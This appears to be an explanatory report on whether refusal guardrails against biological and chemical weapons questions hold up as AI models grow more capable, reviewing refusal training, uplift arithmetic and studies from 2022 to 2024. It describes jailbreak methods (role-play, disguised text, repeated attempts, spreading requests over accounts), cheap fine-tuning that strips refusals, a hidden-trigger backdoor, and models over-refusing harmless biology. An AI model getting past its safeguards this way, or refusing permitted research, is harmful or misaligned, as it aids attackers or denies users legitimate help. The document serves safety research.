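# Can refusal guardrails for mass-casualty questions be trusted as AI models grow more capable?

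## What a refusal guardrail is and what it must do to protect

AI companies train their language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline questions that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Biological and chemical weapons are the main worry. This training, usually called refusal training, is one kind of guardrail, or safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether inside the model or in the software around it. Whether people can trust these guardrails as models grow more capable depends on how often they fail and how much each failure helps the person who caused it.

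Asking a model outright for help with a weapon and seeing whether it declines tests the guardrail only against someone who asks once, in plain words, and then gives up. A person who is serious about mass murder can reword the request, try again the next day, or switch to another company's model. If any of that works, the refusal took a few minutes of the person's time and protected nobody. A refusal also protects nobody if the model couldn't have given useful help anyway.

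### How a model comes to refuse

A language model's knowledge comes from training, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in stages in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. By the end, the model has learned a good deal of chemistry and biology, among other things, but nobody has yet trained it to decline anything.

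Developers add refusals later, through fine-tuning, which is additional training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes the main methods. Developers show the model example conversations in which the right reply to a weapons question is to decline, and they use people's preferences between possible answers as a reward signal. The brief also acknowledges that this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability. What the model learned about pathogens in pre-training remains in its weights.

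A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Most jailbreaks that people post online produce one-off embarrassments and are little evidence of whether a model would help someone build a weapon. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, Davies distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a forbidden domain. Universal jailbreaks matter more here because building a weapon is a long project, and they let a user get accurate answers again and again. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made the same distinction in May 2025 when it introduced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. It said the protections were meant to stop long chains of weapons-related help, not to block single facts that anyone can look up.

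Some jailbreaks are much harder to find than others, even within one model. Davies reports that AISI's testers needed about five hours to break one model's guardrails on biological misuse, and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The company had put more work into biology. So a screenshot of a chatbot saying something vile is weak evidence about its biology guardrail. But five hours is not very long for someone with a plan that takes months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested.

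The other guardrails a company can use depend on who holds the model's weights. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests over the internet. The company can then add other software, such as a safety classifier, which reads requests or responses and blocks those that look harmful. It can also monitor accounts and close them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Its maker cannot recall it, see what people ask it, or stop them from fine-tuning it to remove the refusals.

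Safeguards that block dangerous requests can also block harmless ones, called false positives, because much of biology is dual use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of knowledge about pathogens, which helps vaccine researchers and could also help an attacker. A model could refuse every weapons question by refusing all of biology, so *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, scores whether models refuse the right requests as well as how often they refuse. Companies commonly reduce the burden on legitimate users in two ways. Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and trusted access gives verified users looser safeguards than the general public.

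### Two arguments for calling a model safe

A company that releases a model can defend the decision in two quite different ways, and a guardrail has a different job in each.

The inability argument is that a model is safe because it cannot give meaningful help even if its guardrails fail. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a demanding version, in which the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, including one where somebody runs it without restrictions. To show this, a red team (people who think and act like attackers) works out how someone might use the model to cause the harm. The team then designs substitute tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing either. Evaluators fine-tune the model to do those tasks as well as possible and check that it still fails. The argument does not rely on refusals, so if it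 is sound, the model would be safe even if every jailbreak worked.

The argument is weakest in claiming that the model "cannot" help attackers, because the red team has to think of roughly everything attackers will think of, including ways of combining the model with other software. The argument also stops holding once a model becomes capable enough. Companies mark that point in advance with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards.

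Past the threshold, a company needs the safeguards argument, which claims that a capable model is safe because its protections keep misusers from getting harmful help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguishes this from the inability argument, with explicit mitigations becoming necessary once a model has dangerous capabilities. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through an example of the safeguards argument. Their hypothetical developer starts by admitting that the model would help misusers if it had no safeguards. The developer then has to show that its red team is at least as competent and well paid for the job as the likely attackers, that its test questions match what those attackers would ask, and that it will notice and fix new jailbreaks quickly enough after release.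 Any of these can stop being true when someone posts a new jailbreak method. The argument that a model is unable to help is sturdier while it holds, because a new jailbreak doesn't affect it.

*Safety Cases* predicted that developers would rely first on their models' inability to cause serious harm and then, as models grew stronger, on measures to contain them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicted that inability would be the main argument in early safety cases but was unlikely to remain so.

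### What a leak is worth

A small calculation shows why the handover changes what a guardrail has to achieve. Let N be the number of people who make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack in a year. Let L be the share of them who get usable help from a model, past whatever guardrails it has. Let U be the uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of success over what they could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and so on. Here U is the added probability of success. Then:

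Extra attacks per year = N × L × U

Every number in the table is invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar numerical risk limit for biology and concluded that there was too little evidence.

| Invented case | N | L | U | Extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, leaky guardrail | 200 | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
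| Capable model, same guardrail | 200 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Capable model, much tighter guardrail | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With the weak model, half of all attempters get past the guardrail, and the expected result is one extra attack every thousand years. Removing the guardrail would only double that rate. If a model with a thousand times the uplift had the same guardrail, the expected result would be one extra attack every year. To bring the risk back to its earlier level, the share of attempters who get through would have to fall a thousandfold, from one in two to one in 2,000.

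A guardrail's failure rate matters only in proportion to how dangerous the leaked information is. If testers break a guardrail half the time, the danger could be anywhere from almost none to a great deal.

Uplift can be tiny even where a model's answers are accurate, because an attack involves several steps that must all succeed and a model helps with some more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attempt has one step that depends on knowledge and another that depends on practical skill, and that the practical step succeeds once in 10,000 tries. Raising the knowledge step from a 10% chance to certainty then adds only 0.00009 to the overall chance of success. Anterola and colleagues argue more generally that large gains on the informational steps may add little to the overall chance of success while the physical steps stay very hard. They also warn against relying too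 much on this, since a step with several alternative routes is easier than any one of those routes alone. If a later model starts to help with the practical step, by coaching or troubleshooting, U can rise quickly.

The formula counts attacks but not how many people each would kill. It treats N as fixed, though access to a helpful model might tempt people who would otherwise never have started. It also multiplies averages, which gives the wrong result if the people best at getting past guardrails are the ones who need the least help.

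The published models are more detailed. Anterola and colleagues multiply attempts by chance of success by harm, then adjust the result for how the company releases the AI model. Open weights can score worse than public access through the company's servers. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues replaces the share L with time. Each attempter has a limited number of weeks, and longer efforts are more likely to succeed. The AI model shortens the work, and the guardrail lengthens it by the time spent looking for jailbreaks. On this view, a guardrail that can be broken still works if getting past it takes longer than the AI's help would save. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and their reasoning suits slow projects. It applies less well where a handful of answers would be enough to cause great harm, because the guardrail can then add little delay.

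### What happens when people try again

L is a share of people, whereas tests of guardrails usually report the share of single attempts that get through. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes the two, with one success rate for a single attempt and another for an attacker who keeps trying until an attempt works or the budget runs out.

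Moving from one to the other is simple if the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. Let p be the chance that one try gets harmful help. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a guardrail leaks on 1% of tries, someone who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once. Someone who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance, because the chance that every try fails is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. To keep L at the invented example's 0.0005 when people try a hundred times each, the guardrail could leak on only about one try in 200,000. To confirm that rate directly with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 600,000 tries without a single leak.

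Ordinary safety tests use hundreds or thousands of questions. To get past this limit, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 samples to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is impressive for an extrapolation, but a tenfold margin is still wide for a safety argument that depends on the exact size of L.

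It is also easy to miscount p. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent the same requests several times without changing them. This attack seemed to work 100% of the time when they counted every answer without the usual refusal phrases as a success. The figure fell to 50% when another model judged the content of the answers, and to 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. Only usable help belongs in L. But even at 42%, a model that refused a request once could still give a harmful answer when sent the same words again.

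Real tries are not independent, so the 63% should not be taken literally. Jones and colleagues found that a model can still give harmful answers at a low rate to questions it usually refuses, and that the few questions with the highest rates often account for much of the risk. People also differ in how often they succeed. If one person in a hundred knows a trick that always works, and the other ninety-nine know nothing that ever does, the average leak per try is still 1%, but after a hundred tries each, only 1% of these people have succeeded.

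Attempts also depend on each other in other ways that favour the attacker. People learn from refusals and adjust. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, it will probably work on their next question too, so their chance of success is no longer 1%. If they publish the method, the ninety-nine people who knew nothing can learn from it. A per-try average from a test can therefore overstate the danger from clumsy individuals and badly understate the danger once a good method becomes public.

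Repeated attempts also leave a record, at least on a closed model, so the company can look for probing across a user's whole history, even when no single request would trip a filter. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, with identity checks to make a new account hard to open. If three failed tries ended a person's access for good, a 1% chance of a leak per try would give that person about a 3% chance in total, compared with 63% over a hundred tries.

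That figure assumes that the company recognises the attempts as attacks and that the ban keeps the attacker out. Attackers can spread their requests over several accounts or split them into harmless-looking parts, and a virologist who keeps asking about a hard problem may look much like someone testing the guardrail for gaps. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines and retry for as long as they like, with no account to close and no way for the company that made the model to see their requests.

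## How refusals were trained and why they gave way, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often ignored what its user wanted. In early 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. Within a year or so, companies were using much the same steps to train models to refuse some requests. Several of the weaknesses that researchers then found in these refusals come from how those steps work.

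### Examples, rankings and rewards

OpenAI began with demonstrations. It hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and it fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. Next came preferences. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the contractors' choices. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the reward model puts the chance that a contractor prefers A at:

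1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

In the last step, the language model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model's wording drifted far from that of the version trained on demonstrations, because a model trained only to raise its score can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It also kept training the model to predict ordinary text so that it would not lose older skills. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The last step took less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3.

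These steps teach the model whatever the contractors reward, whether that is helping or refusing. During InstructGPT's training, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues thought their models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could lead to real harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The researchers wrote that the same technique could teach refusals, but they left that for later, partly because whether an answer is harmful depends on where it is used.

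They also reported that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages, even though more than 96% of the training data was in English. This was hopeful because if following instructions generalized that far beyond the training examples, refusing might too.

### Written principles instead of human labels

Anthropic had meanwhile trained an assistant on human feedback to be both helpful and harmless, and had found that the two goals conflicted. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that answers everything with "I don't know" is harmless but useless. Anthropic's contractors had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to dodge controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable message.

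Their alternative replaced the human labels for harmfulness with about ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, which it usually supplied. They then told the model to criticise its answer using one randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer to address the criticism. After several rounds, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the final rewrites.

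A reinforcement learning stage followed, structured like RLHF. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model judged which better fitted a principle. Those judgements were used to train the reward model for harmlessness, while people still ranked answers for helpfulness. Contractors rated the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones that were equally helpful, and it explained its objections where an earlier one had been evasive.

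Bai and colleagues also tested whether AI models could judge answers well enough for this. On 438 pairs of answers, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless one. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that somewhat larger models would match reward models trained on human labels. So at least one part of refusal training, the AI's judging of answers, improves as models grow.

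### A dangerous chemical, before and after training

OpenAI applied these ideas to weapons questions in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks and what the company did about them. OpenAI had brought in more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in chemistry and biological risk, to probe early versions. In one test, an early version of GPT-4 gave the steps for making a dangerous chemical at home. The launched version apologised and declined, after training that included extra data on requests of this kind.

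The early version could have helped a would-be attacker a little. Testers put a set of weapons-related questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. They thought this would help people without scientific training most. But many answers were too vague to use or contained errors that could have set an attacker back, and longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

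After training on human rankings alone, GPT-4 was "still quite brittle". It misbehaved on some harmful requests because the instructions to contractors had not covered them, and it refused some innocent ones. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 as an extra grader, which followed a written rubric to sort answers into categories such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a harmless reply. OpenAI then rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. To help it tell the two apart, OpenAI had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar harmless ones, and trained GPT-4 to answer those.

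OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But the GPT-4 system card acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and that OpenAI had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English.

### Why jailbreaks worked

Four months later, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes for these failures.

One reason refusals gave way is known as competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These goals don't conflict on most requests, but an attacker can write one where refusing would go strongly against the other two, and the model sometimes complies. The conflict also exists during safety training. Two restraints in the InstructGPT recipe keep the model close to its earlier version, so the algorithm always trades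 some safety for some resemblance to that version.

The other cause they give is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model can interpret requests that look nothing like the examples it was trained to refuse, and it answers them as ordinary requests. This weakened the hope raised by InstructGPT, because refusal did not generalise as far as instruction-following, which had extended well beyond its training examples.

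To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues built attacks based on each principle, added some popular ones from the internet, and tried them on two OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own safety tests, which the models had presumably been trained to refuse, and labelled the answers by hand. The figures below are the shares of requests that got an answer on the forbidden topic.

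| Kind of attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play jailbreak | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| A jailbreak using disguised text | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| Best attack for each request | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, the best of three methods succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

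These results also support at least one of the proposed causes, competing objectives. When the researchers altered one attack so that it no longer set the goals against each other, its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. A similar change to another attack cut its success rate from 25% to zero. The evidence is still indirect, because neither company had published the details of its safety training.

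Anthropic had apparently trained Claude against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. Yet Claude also refused a harmless question presented in the same way, and other kinds of attack still worked. Zou and colleagues also showed in 2023 that automated attacks transfer from one family of models to another (cited in DeLeeuw, 2026, *BioRefusalAudit*), so attackers did not have to start afresh with each model.

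Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a successful attack and did not score its quality, although they thought many answers looked informative. Their percentages therefore measure how often refusals failed, but give very little indication of how much an attacker would have gained.

### Does a stronger model need a stronger guardrail?

*Jailbroken* also contains an early version of the argument that guardrails fall further behind as models improve. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. Making a model bigger would not remove competing objectives, which come from what the training rewards. Greater size could worsen mismatched generalisation, because safety training has to cover every new ability and attackers can combine abilities. A weaker model used to filter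 a stronger one would miss harmful messages that only the stronger one could read.

Their best evidence is the attack with disguised text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the text, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could understand it and gave a forbidden answer about a third of the time. The smaller model was protected because it could not read the requests, while GPT-4 became able to read them before it could reliably refuse them.

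The role-play results point the other way. The attack in the table worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the success rate of another popular one fell from 97% to 50%. The experiment can't show whether the overall gap grew, because the best attack for each request succeeded every time on both models. The two models also differed in more than size, since OpenAI had done a lot of additional safety work on GPT-4. The experiment does show that new abilities can create new weaknesses, but two models are too few to tell whether those weaknesses multiply faster than a company can fix them.

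"As sophisticated as the model" also combines two requirements, and a safeguard can meet one without the other. It has to recognise harm, and its training has to cover the forms that harmful requests take. Growth in capability helps with the first, as Bai and colleagues found. OpenAI even had parity in this sense, since GPT-4 graded GPT-4's refusals during training, but the jailbreaks worked anyway. Even a very capable grader can reward a refusal only on requests that somebody thought to include, and the attackers' requests took forms that were missing from the training set.

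The point about weak filters also applies only to filters that pass whatever they can't read. A fairly simple filter could instead block anything it can't read, but it would produce false positives of the kind Claude v1.3 produced on role-play.

Mismatched generalisation has persisted. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports confirming it by combining techniques that safety training can resist individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards against harmful uses of chemistry and biology as improved but still imperfect. The parity argument seems hardest to dispute on a fairly modest point, that each time a model learns to do something new, its maker has to find out whether the refusals still hold there, preferably before anyone else does.

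### Removing refusals for twenty cents

Unlike a jailbreak, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In 2023 OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. A customer uploads example conversations, and OpenAI trains a private copy of the model on them, which the customer can use without receiving the weights. Shops and schools might want this for a chatbot with a particular style or subject.

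In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affected refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of forbidden uses, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates vary because the researchers used different standing instructions with different datasets.

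| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Companies use thousands or even millions of examples to train refusals, so weakening them took far less effort than putting them in. The fine-tuned models answered most of the test requests, even though none of those requests appeared in the fine-tuning data.

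OpenAI's screening of customer uploads flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. Better screening was possible, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst grade when the researchers asked it to judge them. But no screening tool, including GPT-4, flagged any of the ten examples in the table's third row, and they did almost as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the openly harmful ones.

The results for Alpaca and Dolly are harder to dismiss, because ordinary developers used these datasets to make models more helpful. A school that fine-tuned a model on similar data could have weakened the model's refusals without knowing. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on new material may partly erase the model's safety training, or that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, as Wei and colleagues had argued.

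Mixing refusal examples into the customer's data repaired some of this. When the researchers added 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples, the rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. In Alpaca, 500 refusal examples lowered it from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 gave no further improvement. In every case the model stayed less safe than before fine-tuning. Testing each customer's finished model can miss unsafe behavior. The researchers also produced a model that gave the worst-graded answers to only 4.2% of ordinary test requests but to 63.3% of requests containing a hidden trigger, so a company that tested without the trigger would have thought it nearly safe.

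Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. Because OpenAI ran the fine-tuning itself, it could respond by changing the screening, adding safety data or withdrawing the service.

The tests covered 11 kinds of misuse, from malware to fraud, but did not measure expert help with weapons. They still show why a company making the inability argument can't count its model's refusals as evidence.

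### Refusals a few words deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its answers, which they called shallow alignment. This would explain why ten examples could undo the effect of thousands.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one. Safety training changes those probabilities. To see where in an answer they change, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model, which had only been through pre-training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities both models assigned to possible next tokens at each point in the answer.

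They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible next token, they take the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the base model's. They then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability under the trained model. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to tokens that were unlikely under the base model.

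Suppose a model can only refuse or comply. In this invented example, the trained model has a 98% chance of refusing at the first token, and the base model has a 30% chance. The divergence is about 1.09. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the trained model's chance of refusing is 32% and the base model's is still 30%. The divergence is now about 0.001, so safety training has barely changed the model's probabilities at that point.

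Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat and in Gemma-7B-IT, a Google model of similar size. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They also tested the base models, which had no safety training, by starting each answer with the opening words of a refusal. Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a sentence starting as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training needed to add only the opening words.

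The training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the complete answer also has zero probability, even if the model would still be certain to finish it once given the first token. People who write demonstrations don't write answers that turn harmful and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on answers it wrote itself, and once those all begin with a refusal, there are no answers with a different opening to grade.

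So safety relies heavily on the answer opening with a refusal. When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, rising to 57.0% with 40 such tokens. This reliance also helps explain why repeating a request can work. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so an answer occasionally opens with something other than a refusal, and little after that point prevents the model from continuing.

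The same account fits the fine-tuning results. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes came in the first few tokens of its answers. After six updates to the weights, the rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. A small amount of training could undo the refusals because they depended on those first few tokens.

### Attempts to make refusals deeper

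One of two remedies Qi and colleagues tried was to train the model on the missing kind of example, an answer that starts off harmful and then turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these, along with ordinary harmless conversations to preserve its usefulness. Its divergence from the base model then stayed high much further into harmful answers. The failure rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five harmful opening tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Against an automated attack that the examples did not directly resemble, it fell by a smaller proportion, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model lost only a little of its general usefulness. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its refusals, though often less completely than before.

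They proposed addressing that problem with a different training rule, which strongly limits how far fine-tuning may change the first five tokens of an answer and leaves later tokens much freer. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples brought Llama's harmful-answer rate to 88.9%, while the restricted version held it to 4.6%. For Gemma the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. Customers would still get most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Llama scored 98.5 on writing database queries with the restriction and 99.1 without it, though it lost more on school mathematics, scoring 37.4 with the restriction and 41.7 without it.

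These changes are easy to make and have large effects, but the restriction protects a model only if the company runs the fine-tuning and enforces the rule. It does not protect a downloaded model, because the new owner can choose any training rule. Oddly, the restriction works by guarding the shallow part of the refusal, without making the refusal any deeper.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) later examined models' internal activity partway through harmful answers and found a signal of harmfulness that became clearer as the answer went on. The signal was weak at the ordinary words of the answer but strong when the researchers inserted one of the formatting markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A model that has started to give a harmful answer may therefore still represent it internally as harmful, and a defence could check for that at any point.

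*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training itself by doing it in stages. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as a standard method of training on preferences. The difference lasted well beyond the opening tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. However, the measurement used 200 unsafe answers of the same kind as the training data, so it does not address mismatched generalisation, in which a model that firmly refuses familiar requests may still answer unfamiliar ones.

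### An audit of biology refusals in small models

Most of this research used general collections of harmful requests. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, applied the idea of depth to biology in *BioRefusalAudit*, a project built over one weekend in April 2026. It covers five small open-weight models and 75 prompts: 23 on harmless biology, 30 that were dual use and 22 that came close to hazardous subjects.

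The refusals depended heavily on prompt format and answer length, which have nothing to do with danger. Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a small Google model, refused 65 of the 75 prompts when they came in the conversation format it was trained on, and none without it. When DeLeeuw limited answers to 80 tokens, neither that model nor the older Gemma 2 refused anything. Developers sometimes set limits like this to save money, so a model that refuses in a company's tests might behave differently in a developer's product.

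Even the 65 refusals are less reassuring than they seem, because at least 43 of them were to harmless or dual-use questions. Only 22 prompts came near a hazard. Two other models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, refused 95% of the near-hazardous prompts but also 83% and 87% of the harmless ones, respectively. Llama 3.2 1B distinguished between the two kinds best, refusing 91% of the near-hazardous prompts and 30% of the harmless ones.

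The 80-token result is hard to reconcile with shallow alignment. If a refusal sits in the first few words of an answer, a limit of 80 tokens should leave it intact. Perhaps these models refused later in their answers, or perhaps the automated judges misread answers that the limit had cut short. Elsewhere in the project, a software fault in the judging mislabelled 29 of Gemma 2's 75 answers as refusals, an error that DeLeeuw found and corrected.

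The wording of the prompts also mattered. In the main test, Gemma 2 never clearly refused, and it gave hedged replies to all 22 near-hazardous prompts, many of which were worded more like category labels than questions. When DeLeeuw used 100 explicit prompts instead, the model refused 67, complied with 33 and hedged on none.

DeLeeuw also tried to measure directly how deep a refusal goes, by comparing what a model wrote with its internal activity. In 39 of Gemma 2's 67 refusals, internal features associated with hazardous content stayed active, which might mean those refusals were superficial. The measure is at an early stage. DeLeeuw picked the features by statistical association, and many of them seem to respond to technical vocabulary in general. When DeLeeuw recalibrated the measure on differently worded prompts, it ranked harmless and hazardous prompts in the wrong order.

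All five models were much weaker than the strongest of their time, so their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of large commercial systems. The audit is more useful as a way to examine what triggers refusals. Gemma 2 refused between a quarter and a half of the questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal in many places but are not weapons, yet it clearly refused none of the near-hazardous biology questions in the main test. It may have learned to avoid taboo subjects more than dangerous ones, but each group of drug questions had only three or four prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence.

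## Why weak guardrails were judged acceptable, 2023 to 2024

In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published test results for five language models already in public use. Its testers tried to get past the refusals of four of them, using one fairly basic jailbreak per model and up to five attempts at each harmful question. All four complied at least once with almost every question. One complied with as many as 28% of the institute's own harmful questions without any jailbreak.

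The jailbroken models' answers probably stayed accurate, too. When the testers applied the same jailbreaks to harmless questions on similar subjects, they saw no substantial drop in correct answers. They also put more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions to all five models, and most of the models did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour per question. Simple attacks could therefore bypass the guardrails of models with expert-level knowledge. AISI shared its detailed findings with the developers and wrote that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

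Companies already knew that refusals could fail. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. The case for releasing such models anyway was that the answers attackers could get through jailbreaks added little to what they could find elsewhere. The British government similarly asked its AI Safety Institute to assess whether models "meaningfully lower barriers" for attackers. A jailbreak's success rate doesn't measure this effect, known as uplift.

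### Three early attempts to measure uplift

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a classroom exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other chatbots for help causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and gave general guidance on obtaining them. They gave most answers without objection. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks found online, and the third met no refusals.

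This was good evidence that refusals were weak but poor evidence of uplift, because no group worked with a search engine alone for comparison and nobody scored the results. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative exercise. They accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, which they attributed mainly to the public knowing little about which pathogens could cause one. They wanted outside experts to test new models before release, and developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data. They estimated that these papers made up under 1% of PubMed, a large database of biomedical research.

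RAND, an American research organisation, added the missing comparison with teams that had only the internet in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers planning a biological attack, with three teams working on each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

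Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility, B, and four security experts scored its operational feasibility, O. Both scales ran from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined the two into a viability score:

V = √(B × O)

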